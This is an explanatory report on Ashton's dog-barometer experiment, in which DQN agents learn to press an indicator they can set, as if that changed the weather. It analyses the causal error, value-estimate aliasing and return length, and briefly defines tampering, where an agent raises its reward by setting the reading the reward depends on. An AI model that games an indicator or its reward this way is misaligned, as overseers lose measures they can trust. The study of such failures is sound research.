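# Agents that press an indicator to change the thing it measures: spurious causal beliefs and proxy manipulation in learned policies

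## Reading an indicator and setting it

An indicator is an observable reading that goes along with a condition nobody can see directly. The household barometer is the textbook example. Air pressure is invisible, but it moves the barometer and also influences the coming weather, so checking the barometer helps a person decide whether to take a coat. Pushing the needle to "high" would change the barometer but not the weather. Almost every adult knows this, but a machine that learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded starts without that knowledge. Under some conditions it learns to push the needle, as though a high reading caused good weather.

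People make the same kind of error with less obvious instruments. Social scientists call it Goodhart's law or Campbell's law, often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, treats it as a mistake in causal inference, in which a decision-maker tries to influence a variable that correlates with the goal but does not reliably cause it. Ashton turns the mistake into a toy problem that a reader can solve by hand.

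In the problem, a dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. It can see the current weather through a window, but it cares about the weather during the walk, which depends on the current air pressure. It cannot see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that reads either high or low. Pressing a button on the barometer makes the next reading high, whatever the pressure is.

The hidden state here is air pressure, meaning the unobserved condition that moves the indicator and also affects the outcome that earns the agent its reward. The indicator is the barometer reading, which the agent in the dog example can also set. Pressing means setting the indicator's reading without changing the hidden state, as the dog does with its button, or as a schoolchild does by holding a thermometer against a warm lamp.

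### A high reading as evidence

In the simplest version of Ashton's problem, pressure is high or low with equal chance in every period, regardless of what it was in the period before. The barometer matches the pressure 90% of the time. The next period's weather also matches it 90% of the time, where a match means sun after high pressure and rain after low. The two kinds of mismatch are independent, so a faulty reading has no bearing on whether the weather turns out freakish. Over 1,000 periods in which nobody touches the button, these are the expected counts (own arithmetic from Ashton's parameters, like the probabilities and action values that follow):

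| Pressure | Reading | Sun follows | Rain follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 405 | 45 |
| High | Low | 45 | 5 |
| Low | High | 5 | 45 |
| Low | Low | 45 | 405 |

The barometer reads high in 500 of the 1,000 periods, and sun follows in 410 of those, so P(sun | reading high) = 0.82, where the vertical bar means "given that". Adding the probabilities of the two ways sun can follow a high reading gives the same number. The reading is correct with probability 0.9, and sun then follows with probability 0.9. The reading is wrong with probability 0.1, meaning the pressure is low, and sun then follows with probability 0.1. The total is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a low reading, the probability of sun is 0.18.

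That is a big gap, and there is a tempting definition of causation that would turn it straight into a causal claim. On this definition, one event causes another if the second is more probable when the first occurs than when it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses a barometer to show why the definition fails. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and shortly afterwards brings on a storm. The falling mercury makes a storm more probable, and yet it does nothing to produce one. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated although neither causes the other. (Some writers are stricter. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, keep the word for common causes that the learner does not observe. The dog's air pressure qualifies either way.)

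We can check for this pattern by holding the common cause fixed and seeing whether the correlation survives, a test the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named screening off. In the top two rows of the table, where pressure is high, sun follows a high reading in 405 of 450 cases and a low reading in 45 of 50, which is 90% both times. In the bottom two rows, where pressure is low, it is 10% both times. Someone who already knew the pressure would learn nothing about the weather from the barometer, so the reading is useful to the dog only because the dog doesn't know the pressure.

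### A high reading that somebody made

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The dog's graph has arrows from pressure to the reading, from pressure to the next period's weather, and from the button to the reading. It has no arrow from the reading to the weather. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the missing arrows express the graph's assumptions. Drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength we can then estimate from data, while leaving one out assumes that the influence is zero.

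Pearl also supplied the notation do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that X equals x. He defines the operation as replacing the rule that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other rule in the model unchanged. On the graph, this erases all the arrows that point into X. When the dog presses the button, it erases the arrow from pressure to the reading but leaves the arrow from pressure to the weather.

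The probabilities after a press follow mechanically. With the button untouched, the probability of any combination of the three variables is a product with one factor for each:

P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(weather | pressure)

Setting the reading to high removes the middle factor, because pressure no longer has any say in the reading. What remains is P(pressure) × P(weather | pressure). Summing over the two possible pressures gives

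P(sun | do(reading high)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A dog that sees a high reading on an untouched barometer can expect sun 82% of the time. A dog that has pressed the barometer to make it read high can expect sun only half the time, which is how often the sun shines in the dog's Scotland. The press also makes the reading useless for judging the pressure during that period. A high reading on an untouched barometer means high pressure nine times out of ten, but after a press the reading is always high, and the pressure is equally likely to be high or low.

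Schulte and Poupart give a medical example of the same gap. Visits to the doctor correlate with illness, so the probability of illness given a visit is high. But visits don't cause illness, so avoiding the doctor does not prevent it. The probability of illness given do(visit) is therefore just the ordinary rate in the population.

Even a careful observer who didn't know how barometers work could not have worked out the 0.5 from the table alone, however large the table was. A graph in which the reading drives the pressure and the pressure drives the weather is physically absurd, but it fits the counts perfectly. It too implies that reading and weather are unrelated once pressure is held fixed, and with suitable numbers on its arrows it reproduces all eight cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a chain of three variables, in either direction, and a common cause with two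 effects yield the same pattern of dependence, so probabilities alone cannot distinguish them. But the two graphs imply different effects of pressing. If the reading drove the pressure, P(sun | do(reading high)) would be 0.82, and the dog would be right to press.

Pearl concludes that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that passive observation cannot test. Testing it requires an intervention. Suppose the agent presses the button in 1,000 periods and goes out each time. The absurd graph predicts 820 sunny walks, so a count of about 500 would refute it.

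### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, so in principle it can run that test. Only a few terms are needed, and the dog example can explain most of them.

At each step the agent receives an observation and then takes an action. The dog observes the barometer reading and the view from the window, and it can wait, press the button, leave with a coat on, or leave without one. A reward is a number that scores the result. Ashton gives the dog 8 for walking without a coat in the sun and −8 for walking without one in the rain. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the observation, for example "leave without a coat if the reading is high, otherwise wait".

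An agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, which can arrive over many steps. A discount factor normally gives later rewards less weight in that sum. Ashton uses a factor of 0.95, so a reward of 8 counts as 7.6 if it arrives one period later and 7.22 if it arrives two periods later. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of an action as the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy from then on.

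Leaving the house ends the dog's problem, so the value of leaving is easy to compute. When the barometer reads high and the dog hasn't touched it, going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12. When it reads high because the dog has just pressed it, the same action is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. A learning algorithm can't do this calculation because it isn't given the probabilities. It has to estimate the values from the rewards in its trials, and then prefer the actions with the higher estimates.

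A high reading looks the same to the dog whether the pressure or its own paw produced it. A problem is partially observable when the agent's observations leave out part of what determines the future, and fully observable (a Markov decision process) when the current state contains everything relevant. The dog's problem is partially observable because the pressure is hidden. Ashton acknowledges this in a footnote but deliberately treats the problem as fully observable, as a hurried practitioner might.

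It also matters whose experience the agent learns from. In on-policy learning, the agent learns only from data its current policy has just produced. In off-policy learning, it also uses data from other policies, which may include its own earlier ones. Off-policy algorithms commonly keep past experience in a replay buffer and draw batches from it for each update. As Schulte and Poupart describe it, the buffer fills up with samples from every policy the agent has followed so far, so it mixes early, clumsy experiments with later, practised behaviour. Ashton trained one algorithm of each type on the dog's problem, and when the pressure was hidden, only the off-policy one learned to press.

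In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, often of somebody else's behaviour, and cannot try anything out until the learning is over. The people or machines in the records may have seen things that the learner does not. Schulte and Poupart adapt an example in which a driving system learns from drone recordings of traffic. The recordings show where the cars are but not their tail lights, which were one of the things the human drivers responded to when they braked. The data therefore omit a cause of the recorded actions.

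Deng and colleagues observe that a policy is itself an intervention. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions is running experiments, even if nobody designed them, while an agent that reuses old or borrowed data is more exposed to spurious correlations. For the dog, every press is an intervention, do(reading high), and every walk that follows tests the absurd graph. This doesn't guarantee that the algorithm keeps the results of those tests separate from the walks the dog took on untouched readings.

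### Using, mistaking and exploiting the reading

An agent that can both read an indicator and set it by pressing a button can behave in three ways. It follows the intended strategy when it uses the reading as information about the hidden state and chooses its other actions accordingly, like a dog that leaves its coat at home only when an untouched barometer reads high. It engages in mistaken pressing when pressing lowers its own reward and rests on a spurious causal belief, which is a belief, stated or implicit in the policy's value estimates, that setting a variable changes an outcome with which it is only correlated. It engages in profitable pressing, or tampering, when pressing raises its reward because the reward depends by design on the reading, as it would if the owner ignored the weather and gave the dog a biscuit whenever the barometer read high.

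## The dog barometer experiment

By 2020, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values of actions, had mastered chess, Go and a range of computer games, but researchers in the field seldom discussed causality. Perhaps the networks learned causal structure during training, or perhaps the games had such simple causal structure that it never mattered. Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, built the dog's problem to find out which, drawing on a barometer example in a lecture by Ricardo Silva. The problem is small enough that we can work out the right answer on paper and compare it with what a standard algorithm learns.

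### Four actions and a walk

Of the dog's four actions, waiting and pressing keep it indoors for another period, while leaving with or without a coat ends the episode, meaning one complete run of the problem from the first reading to the walk. The reward for leaving depends on the weather during the walk:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

The dog loses 1 unit of reward for each period it spends waiting or pressing. The best rainy walk earns only half as much as the best sunny one, so the dog has a reason to wait inside for better weather.

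The press takes effect one period later. By then the simulation has drawn a new pressure, and if the dog now leaves, the weather on its walk depends on the new pressure.

Waiting carries the same penalty as pressing the button, but it gives the dog an unaltered reading of the same new pressure. The dog could ignore that reading and act as it would have after pressing, so waiting is never worse than pressing, and it is better whenever the reading would change the dog's choice. The dog therefore never has a good reason to press the button.

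### Two algorithms, eighty dogs

Ashton trained agents with two widely used algorithms, DQN and A2C. DQN (deep Q-network), which had earlier learned to play Atari games, is off-policy and uses a replay buffer. Its neural network takes an observation and estimates the value of each action, and the finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is on-policy. It trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of how much reward to expect from each observation (the critic).

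Both implementations came from Stable-Baselines3, a free software library, and Ashton kept the default settings. The networks were feed-forward, with two layers of 64 units, so their output depended only on the current observation. They had no memory to record that the dog had just pressed the button.

The documentation gives some idea of the defaults. According to Stable-Baselines3's *A2C* page, A2C updates its network after every five steps in each copy of the environment and uses no replay buffer. For DQN, a later release lists a default buffer of a million steps. Ashton trained DQN for 100,000 episodes and A2C, which learns this problem more efficiently, for 20,000. A dog that chose among its four actions at random would leave after two steps on average, so 100,000 episodes come to roughly 200,000 steps (own arithmetic). If Ashton's version had a buffer of the same size, the buffer never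 filled up and still held the earliest random presses at the end of training.

Ashton trained each algorithm with the pressure hidden from the dog and, as a baseline, with the pressure visible. Both setups were run in two versions of Scotland, one where pressure changes at random from period to period and one where it tends to persist. Ashton ran the training ten times in each of the eight conditions and evaluated the resulting policies over 10,000 episodes.

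### What the dogs learned

The last column below gives the average reward each listed policy should earn under Ashton's parameters. These averages are this report's own calculations, explained later. The other figures are Ashton's.

| Pressure over time | Pressure | Algorithm | Policies learned in 10 runs | Mean reward | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Visible | A2C | 7 wait for high, 3 dress by the reading | 4.80 | 4.82 |
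| Random | Visible | DQN | 10 wait for high | 5.39 | 5.40 |
| Random | Hidden | A2C | 10 wait for high | 4.15 | 4.12 |
| Random | Hidden | DQN | 10 press when low | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| Persistent | Visible | A2C | 10 dress by the pressure | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| Persistent | Visible | DQN | 10 dress by the pressure | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Persistent | Hidden | A2C | 10 dress by the reading, but wait if it is low and the sun is out | 3.58 | 3.69 |
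| Persistent | Hidden | DQN | 8 press when low, 2 press unless it is high and the sun is out | 0.87 | 0.82 |

When the pressure was hidden, the DQN dogs pressed the barometer in all twenty runs and the A2C dogs in none. Where pressure was random, every DQN dog learned to press the barometer if it read low and to go out without a coat if it read high. The DQN dogs' average reward was about half that of the A2C dogs, which waited for a high reading.

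In the baseline, where the dog could see the pressure, DQN found the best policy in all ten runs and never pressed the button. So it had enough training to solve a problem of this size, and it had no general tendency to press the button. Ashton suspects that the pressing seen when the pressure was hidden comes from the replay buffer, which mixes walks based on untouched readings with walks based on pressed ones.

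A2C's record is less tidy. With random pressure in plain view, it missed the best policy in three runs out of ten, although it found the best policy every time when the pressure was hidden and the problem was harder. The text of the paper describes the three stragglers as dressing according to the barometer, which would mean that they ignored the better information in front of them. The rewards fit that description. Seven dogs earning 5.40 and three earning 3.48 average 4.82, whereas three dogs that dressed by the pressure itself would have brought the average up to 5.16. (If the table had swapped its counts, so that seven dogs dressed by the pressure and three waited, the average would be 4.84, which fits about as well.)

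### Checking the rewards by hand

All the values in this part are own arithmetic from Ashton's parameters. With random pressure, the dog's prospects on leaving are as follows:

| What the dog sees | With a coat | Without a coat |
|---|---|---|
| High reading, untouched | −5.84 | 5.12 |
| Low reading | 1.84 | −5.12 |
| High reading after a press | −2 | 0 |

The 1.84, for example, comes from an 82% chance of rain after a low reading: 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84.

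A dog that dresses by the reading and leaves at once gets 5.12 half the time and 1.84 the other half, so this policy averages 3.48 before discounting.

A dog that waits for a high reading always gets 5.12, minus 1 for each period it waits. The barometer reads high half the time, so the dog waits one period on average, and the policy has an expected value of 5.12 − 1 = 4.12.

The pressing dog also gets 5.12 when the first reading is high. When the reading is low, the dog loses 1 for pressing and then takes a walk worth 0. Its average is 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.06.

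Ashton's means of 4.15 and 2.05 agree closely with this. The differences are well within the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of an average over 10,000 episodes, which is between 0.06 and 0.08 here. The agreement also implies that the waiting cost, which Ashton calls optional, was switched on, because without it the waiting policy would average 5.12 and the pressing policy 2.56. The reported rewards must also be undiscounted, since a discount factor of 0.95 would lower the waiting policy's average to 3.92.

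According to the paper's text, waiting for a high reading is the most efficient strategy when the pressure is random, but the caption of the results table labels the optimal strategy that A2C recovered as dressing by the reading. The caption is wrong, because waiting is worth 4.12 and dressing by the reading only 3.48. The dogs' mean of 4.15 also confirms that they were waiting.

Discounting doesn't change the ranking, though it isn't certain which discount factor the algorithms used. Ashton specifies 0.95 for the problem but also reports using the library's default parameters, which include a discount factor of 0.99. After a low reading, waiting is worth 2.73 at 0.95 and 3.04 at 0.99, compared with 1.84 for leaving in a coat. The factor would have to fall to about 0.82 before leaving in a coat became the better choice.

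The pressing dog still does better than a dog with no barometer, which can do no better than an average reward of 0, by going out without a coat. The pressing dog uses the barometer correctly when the first reading is high, which is half the time. Someone who looked only at its average reward would conclude that it had learned something useful from the barometer.

### When the pressure persists

In the second experiment, pressure is autocorrelated, staying the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. Waiting becomes less attractive because low pressure now tends to be followed by more low pressure. The view from the window becomes useful because the current weather is a clue to the last period's pressure, which in turn is a clue to the present pressure.

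Suppose the sun is out. Pressure was then high in the last period with probability 0.9, and it is high now with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The dog can combine this with the barometer. On an untouched first reading, it faces one of four situations (own arithmetic, like the other values in this part):

| Weather now | Reading | How often | Chance of sun on the walk | Better way to leave | Worth |
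|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | High | 33% | 86% | No coat | 5.82 |
| Rain | High | 17% | 74% | No coat | 3.76 |
| Sun | Low | 17% | 26% | Coat | 0.82 |
| Rain | Low | 33% | 14% | Coat | 2.36 |

In the third row, the window and the barometer disagree, and wearing a coat in the sun greatly reduces the reward. If the dog waits there and keeps following the same rule afterwards, its expected return is about 2.07, compared with 0.82 for leaving. In the other three situations, it does better to leave at once. A2C found exactly this policy in all ten runs. Because the policy is fairly subtle, luck is a less likely explanation for A2C's success.

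The policy should earn 3.69 on average, though, and the A2C dogs earned 3.58, about halfway down to the 3.48 expected from always dressing by the reading. If Ashton spread 10,000 episodes over the ten runs, the shortfall is roughly two standard errors, so chance could account for it. If each run had its own 10,000 episodes, chance would be a poor explanation. Ashton doesn't say which. Either way, identifying the policy depends more on Ashton's count of strategies than on the mean.

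Persistent pressure makes pressing much worse for the DQN dogs, because they press when the reading is low, and a low reading now means that pressure will probably stay low in the next period. The chance of high pressure after the press is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3, so the chance of sun on the walk falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Leaving without a coat at that point is worth −2.56, and the press subtracts another 1, for a total of −3.56. Averaged with the 5.12 from high first readings, this gives the policy a value of 0.78.

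Two of the ten DQN dogs learned to press except when the barometer read high and the sun was shining. Ashton counts this as an improvement because these dogs take some notice of the window. Their policy is slightly better, with a value of 0.97 compared with 0.78 for the other eight dogs. These values average 0.82 across the ten dogs, close to the reported 0.87.

Both policies do worse than a dog with no barometer, which would average 1.24 by looking out of the window and wearing its coat only if it was raining. In the first experiment the mistaken pressing cancelled only part of the barometer's benefit, but here the loss from pressing is larger than the benefit.

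### How much the experiment can support

Ashton's experiment leaves little doubt that a standard algorithm with standard settings can learn to press an indicator even though pressing it doesn't improve its reward. The failure appeared in all twenty runs with hidden pressure, and its size matches the calculated size. Comparison with the visible-pressure baseline links the failure to the missing variable.

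The contrast between the algorithms is harder to interpret. Ashton summarises it as the off-policy method being tricked and the on-policy method escaping, but the experiment tested only one algorithm of each type, and DQN and A2C also differ in how they explore, how many steps of reward go into each update, and how long Ashton trained them. The experiment did not vary these differences one at a time, so it can't show which of them matters. Ashton found A2C's success surprising because the dog's observations contain little information about whether the barometer is working properly, and leaves open whether that success was an artefact of this environment.

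Ten runs per condition are also too few to rule out occasional failures. An algorithm that found the right policy only 74% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about 5% of the time (own arithmetic). Repeating the training shows how reliable the result is with these rewards and probabilities, but not what would happen with a less accurate barometer or a smaller penalty for the coat.

The test could be criticized as unfair because Ashton knew that the pressure was hidden but treated the problem as fully observable and gave the networks no memory. Ashton also didn't use existing methods for problems with hidden variables. The paper concedes all of this, and also that adding past observations and actions to what the dog sees might solve the problem. Ashton suggests trying a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

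Ashton's defence is that real applications almost always have hidden variables, and that causes can go on having effects for arbitrarily long, so no fixed amount of added history is sure to be enough. Every model of a real problem is wrong somewhere, and it helps to know which errors are dangerous. This is a reasonable case for studying the problem, but it doesn't establish how often practitioners would run into it. The dog's observations omit whether it has just pressed the button, which is the one fact that would expose the mistake, and a competent designer might well have included it.

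Ashton knew of no AI research that had explicitly identified an error of this kind. The paper offers only one possible natural example, an agent by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that learned an internal model of the computer game Doom. The agent sometimes found strategies that worked in its model but failed in the real game. Like the dog, it relied on a regularity that broke down once the agent acted on it, but a flawed model of a game can fail for many reasons unrelated to confounding.

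The experiment is also the work of a single author, and a short search found no replication or extension, though it could easily have missed one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the article in its references. Ashton put the code for the environment and the tests online, and hoped to build an open library of similar causal problems for researchers to test new algorithms on.

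## How a value estimate comes to favour pressing

The DQN dogs had plenty of evidence that pressing the barometer didn't work. Half of their walks after a press were rainy, and the algorithm recorded the reward from every one, but it credited those rewards to the wrong earlier actions. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are this report's own calculations from Ashton's parameters, with random pressure and a discount factor of 0.95.

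### One entry for two situations

The simplest way to store action values is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each action. DQN uses a neural network instead, but the dog sees only four combinations of weather and reading, and a network can fit four rows about as well as a table. When pressure is random, the view from the window carries no information, so we need only two rows, "high" and "low".

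The "high" row covers both untouched readings, where leaving without a coat is worth 5.12, and pressed ones, where it is worth 0. The agent treats the two as one state because they look the same to it, which is called aliasing. The table therefore holds a single value for leaving without a coat at a high reading. That value settles at the average of 5.12 and 0, weighted by how often coatless walks follow each kind of reading in the records.

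Let f be the pressed share: among recorded exits without a coat on a high reading, the fraction in which a press had set the reading. The cell then holds

(1 − f) × 5.12 + f × 0 = 5.12(1 − f)

For example, if f is 0.4, the cell holds 3.07, which is too low for an untouched reading and too high for a pressed one.

### What the algorithm credits to a press

DQN is built on an older rule called Q-learning. After each step, Q-learning performs a one-step backup, which means that it estimates the action's value from the immediate reward plus the stored value of the next observation. In symbols,

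Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here Q(o, a) is the cell for action a on observation o, r is the reward, o′ is the next observation and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over the actions a′ available at o′. The learning rate α sets how far the cell moves towards its target.

Suppose the table holds a value of 3.07 for leaving without a coat on a high reading. The dog sees a low reading and presses, for a reward of −1. It then sees a high reading, leaves without a coat and gets rained on, for a reward of −8. The algorithm first moves the value of pressing towards −1 + 0.95 × 3.07 = 1.92, a target that does not depend on the rain. It then moves the value of leaving without a coat on a high reading towards −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value drops from 3.07 to 1.96.

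So the rain does reach the press eventually, because the next press will draw on the lowered cell. But walks on untouched readings feed the same cell, and most of them are sunny, so they keep raising it again. Over many episodes, pressing on a low reading comes to look worth

−1 + 0.95 × 5.12(1 − f)

The dog's alternative is to put on its coat and leave at once, which is worth 1.84 on a low reading.

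| Pressed share f | No coat on "high" looks worth | Pressing on "low" looks worth | Better than the coat's 1.84? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.12 | 3.86 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 2.89 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 3.07 | 1.92 | Just |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 1.43 | No |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | No |

Pressing and the coat have equal values when 4.864(1 − f) = 2.84, which gives f ≈ 0.416. Below that share, pressing has the higher value in the table.

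The true value of pressing is −1 in every row if the dog then leaves without a coat. The estimate is correct only when f is 1, meaning that every recorded exit of this kind followed a press, and is furthest from the truth when f is 0. A dog that has hardly ever walked out after a press therefore overrates pressing the most, because almost none of the outcomes in the "high" cell came after a press.

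Waiting is the best action on a low reading, but it never ranks first, whatever the value of f. Pressing always leads to the "high" row, while waiting leads there only half the time and to the "low" row otherwise. If the "high" row looks better than the "low" row, pressing therefore looks better than waiting. If it doesn't, waiting carries a penalty of 1 and leads to nothing better than the dog already has, so leaving in the coat looks better.

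### Where a share of 0.4 comes from

In the usual setup, the dog picks among its four actions at random at the start of training. Two of the four end the episode, so episodes last two periods on average at this stage.

Half of the later periods follow a wait and half follow a press. Per episode, then, the dog spends 1.5 periods looking at an untouched barometer and 0.5 looking at a pressed one. Untouched barometers read high half the time, giving 0.75 periods, and pressed ones always do, giving 0.5. A random dog is equally likely to leave without a coat in any of these periods, so

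f = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4

That is just under the threshold of 0.416. By default, DQN in a later release of Stable-Baselines3 takes 50,000 steps before it starts learning, and its exploration rate begins at 100%. If the version Ashton used had the same defaults, the network first learned from roughly 25,000 episodes of this random phase, with an f of about 0.4.

However, pressing looks better than the coat by only 0.08, and with that many episodes the chance error in the comparison is about 0.1. Random exploration alone would therefore not reliably produce ten pressing dogs out of ten. With the library's default discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.44 and the margin to 0.20, which makes the result easier to explain. With either discount factor, f changes once the dog acts on what it has learned, so the formula gives how strongly the estimate favours pressing at a given f,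 but not the value of f when training ends.

Persistent pressure is harder to explain this way. In that setting, a low reading usually comes with rain outside the window. With records from a random dog, the one-step backup values pressing in that situation at about 1.7 and leaving in a coat at 2.36, yet all ten DQN dogs learned to press there. If the records contained almost no presses, the backup would value pressing at about 3.1, so a fall in the pressed share later in training could explain their behaviour. The published results don't show whether this happened.

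### The general result from 1994

The dog's formula is a special case of something that researchers worked out long before deep reinforcement learning. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, asked what the standard algorithms learn when an agent treats its sensor readings as though they were complete descriptions of the world. They proved that Q-learning still converges if the agent explores with a fixed policy that tries every action, but that it converges to the solution of

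Q(X, a) = Σ P(s | X, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(X′ | s, a) max Q(X′, a′)]

X is an observation and s is one of the true situations that could lie behind it. The first sum runs over those situations and the second over the possible next observations X′. R(s, a) is the expected reward. The weight P(s | X, a) is how often situation s lies behind observation X when the exploring agent takes action a. For the dog leaving without a coat on a high reading, the weight on "pressed" is f. (The theorem covers processes that run forever, while the dog's end with a walk, but the averaging is the same.)

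These weights depend on how the agent behaves while it is learning. In a fully observable problem, Q-learning finds the best policy however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm has this advantage when part of the state is hidden. Two dogs in identical houses would learn different values for pressing if one had pressed more often during training.

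Their paper also includes an example, credited to Richard Sutton, that closely resembles the dog's mistake. Two observations lead to the same third observation, with no reward on the way. From there, the agent reliably collects a reward of 2 on the next step if it came from one of them, but not if it came from the other. TD(0), a method that evaluates a fixed policy by one-step backups, gives both starting observations the same value because it uses only the immediate reward and the stored value of the next observation. In the dog's case, the two routes to the third observation are a high reading that arose without pressing and one produced by pressing.

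They also prove that confusing just two states can make an agent lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. In their proof, the two states require different actions, so an agent without memory cannot act well. By contrast, the dog's best policy under random pressure needs no memory, provided the dog never presses. DQN could represent that policy but didn't find it, because without a record of the last action it couldn't value a press correctly.

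### Replay, or the length of the return?

Ashton suggests two related reasons for DQN's failure. The first is that the experience replay buffer stores each step separately, without the action that preceded it, so the good rewards from genuine high readings get mixed with the poor ones from pressed readings. The second is that off-policy updating credits policies that press with the success of policies that don't. On this account, A2C avoids the failure because it is on-policy, and its current policy contains some information about what the dog did before.

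Any table with one "high" row mixes the two kinds of walk, even if the algorithm uses each step once and then discards it, so the mixing doesn't require a replay buffer. A buffer can change the proportions by keeping old records in use.

On-policy learning doesn't remove the error either. Suppose a dog already follows the best policy and presses only occasionally, to explore. Its f is close to 0, so the "high" row is worth about 5.12 and a one-step backup values pressing at 3.86, while waiting is worth 2.73. An on-policy learner that relied on one-step backups would therefore rate pressing above waiting and start to abandon the best policy.

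But A2C, as Ashton ran it, didn't rely on one-step backups. Daley and Amato, in *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay*, define the n-step return, which adds up n actual rewards before it falls back on a stored value:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(oₙ₊₁, a′)

With n = 1 this is the Q-learning target. With n = 2, a press followed by a walk in the rain gets −1 + 0.95 × (−8) = −8.6, and a press followed by a walk in the sun gets 6.6. The two are equally likely, so the average is −1, the true value. The "high" cell no longer affects the target, because the episode ends before the algorithm needs a stored value.

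Two editions of the Stable-Baselines3 documentation for A2C list five-step updates and a gae_lambda setting of 1.0. At that setting, A2C adds up all the rewards from the action to the end of the five-step batch, or to the end of the episode if that comes first. It uses a stored value only if the batch ends before the episode does. Ashton doesn't name the library version.

A press on the fifth step of a batch still gets a one-step backup, because the walk falls into the next batch. If presses are spread evenly over the five positions and the dog walks out straight after each one, the estimate is the true −1 four times out of five and the inflated 3.86 once. The average, about −0.03, is still too high but well below the 2.73 for waiting, so these estimates don't push A2C away from the best policy.

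The length of the return therefore explains the contrast between the algorithms at least as well as replay and off-policy updating do. It also explains the A2C success that surprised Ashton. A2C could succeed without information about whether the barometer was working, because it counted the walk that followed against each press.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Ashton's results fit both accounts. Changing one feature at a time would tell them apart:

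| Change | If replay and off-policy updating are to blame | If one-step returns are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| A2C with one-step returns | Still waits for a high reading | Drifts away from waiting |
| DQN with multi-step returns | Still presses | Stops pressing |
| DQN with the last action added to its input | Stops pressing | Stops pressing |

On both accounts, the last change should stop the dogs from pressing. Once the input includes the previous action, "high after a press" has its own row, so no mixing can occur. The dog's best option after a press is then to wait for a fresh reading, which makes pressing on a low reading worth 1.59, less than the coat. The experiment would still be worth running to check that aliasing causes the failure at all. If the dogs kept pressing, that would be evidence against both accounts.

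The first change is the easiest to make, because A2C's return length is a setting. Stable-Baselines3 lists no equivalent setting for DQN, so a tester would have to modify the code, but DQN can work with multi-step returns. Daley and Amato gave DQN a replay memory that stores λ-returns, weighted averages of n-step returns of every length, and found that it could improve performance on Atari games even when part of the game state was hidden.

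Longer returns also complicate off-policy learning. A two-step return includes the dog's next action, which was random in the early records. A two-step DQN trained only on those records would value pressing and waiting equally, at about −0.70, because a dog that ignores the barometer gains nothing from a fresh reading. The dog would stop pressing but put on its coat instead of waiting, and would learn that waiting is better only after collecting better data. A test of this kind should therefore count presses as well as check whether the dog finds the best policy.

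Ashton ran none of these variants, and whether anyone else has is unclear.

### Evidence from other hidden-state problems

Loch and Singh (1998) ran a similar comparison on other problems more than twenty years earlier, in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*. They disputed the common view that hidden states made the standard algorithms useless, arguing that the theory behind it described worst cases and applied only to algorithms without eligibility traces. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent observation–action pairs. When a reward arrives, the algorithm updates all the pairs in the record, changing the most recent ones the most, so an action receives some of the credit or blame for rewards that arrive several steps later.

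Loch and Singh tested Sarsa(λ), an on-policy relative of Q-learning with such traces, on four problems from the literature. In a grid world where many squares looked alike, the learned policy needed a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that always knew where it was. In an office-navigation problem, it reached the goal in 77% of trials. The best method in an earlier study, which kept track of where the agent might be, reached it in 58.6%. In a smaller grid world, they checked all 4,096 memoryless policies and confirmed that the algorithm had found the best one.

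In *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies*, Loch then shortened the traces to test how much their length mattered. With a one-step trace, which amounts to a one-step backup, the algorithm failed on three of the four problems. It reached the grid-world goal only from squares within seven steps of it, succeeded in 51% of the office trials, and never reached the goal in a space shuttle docking task. With a two-step trace, it found the best known memoryless policy on all four problems. Loch tried and failed to construct a problem that needed a longer trace.

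Sarsa is on-policy, and these experiments used no replay buffer. One-step learning still failed, and one extra step of actual reward was enough to fix it. Two steps would also be enough for the dog, because the walk comes directly after the press. This makes explanations based on replay less necessary, but it doesn't rule them out for the dog, because none of the four problems contains an indicator that the agent can set, and Loch offers no theory of why such short traces work so well.

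### What a value table can be said to believe

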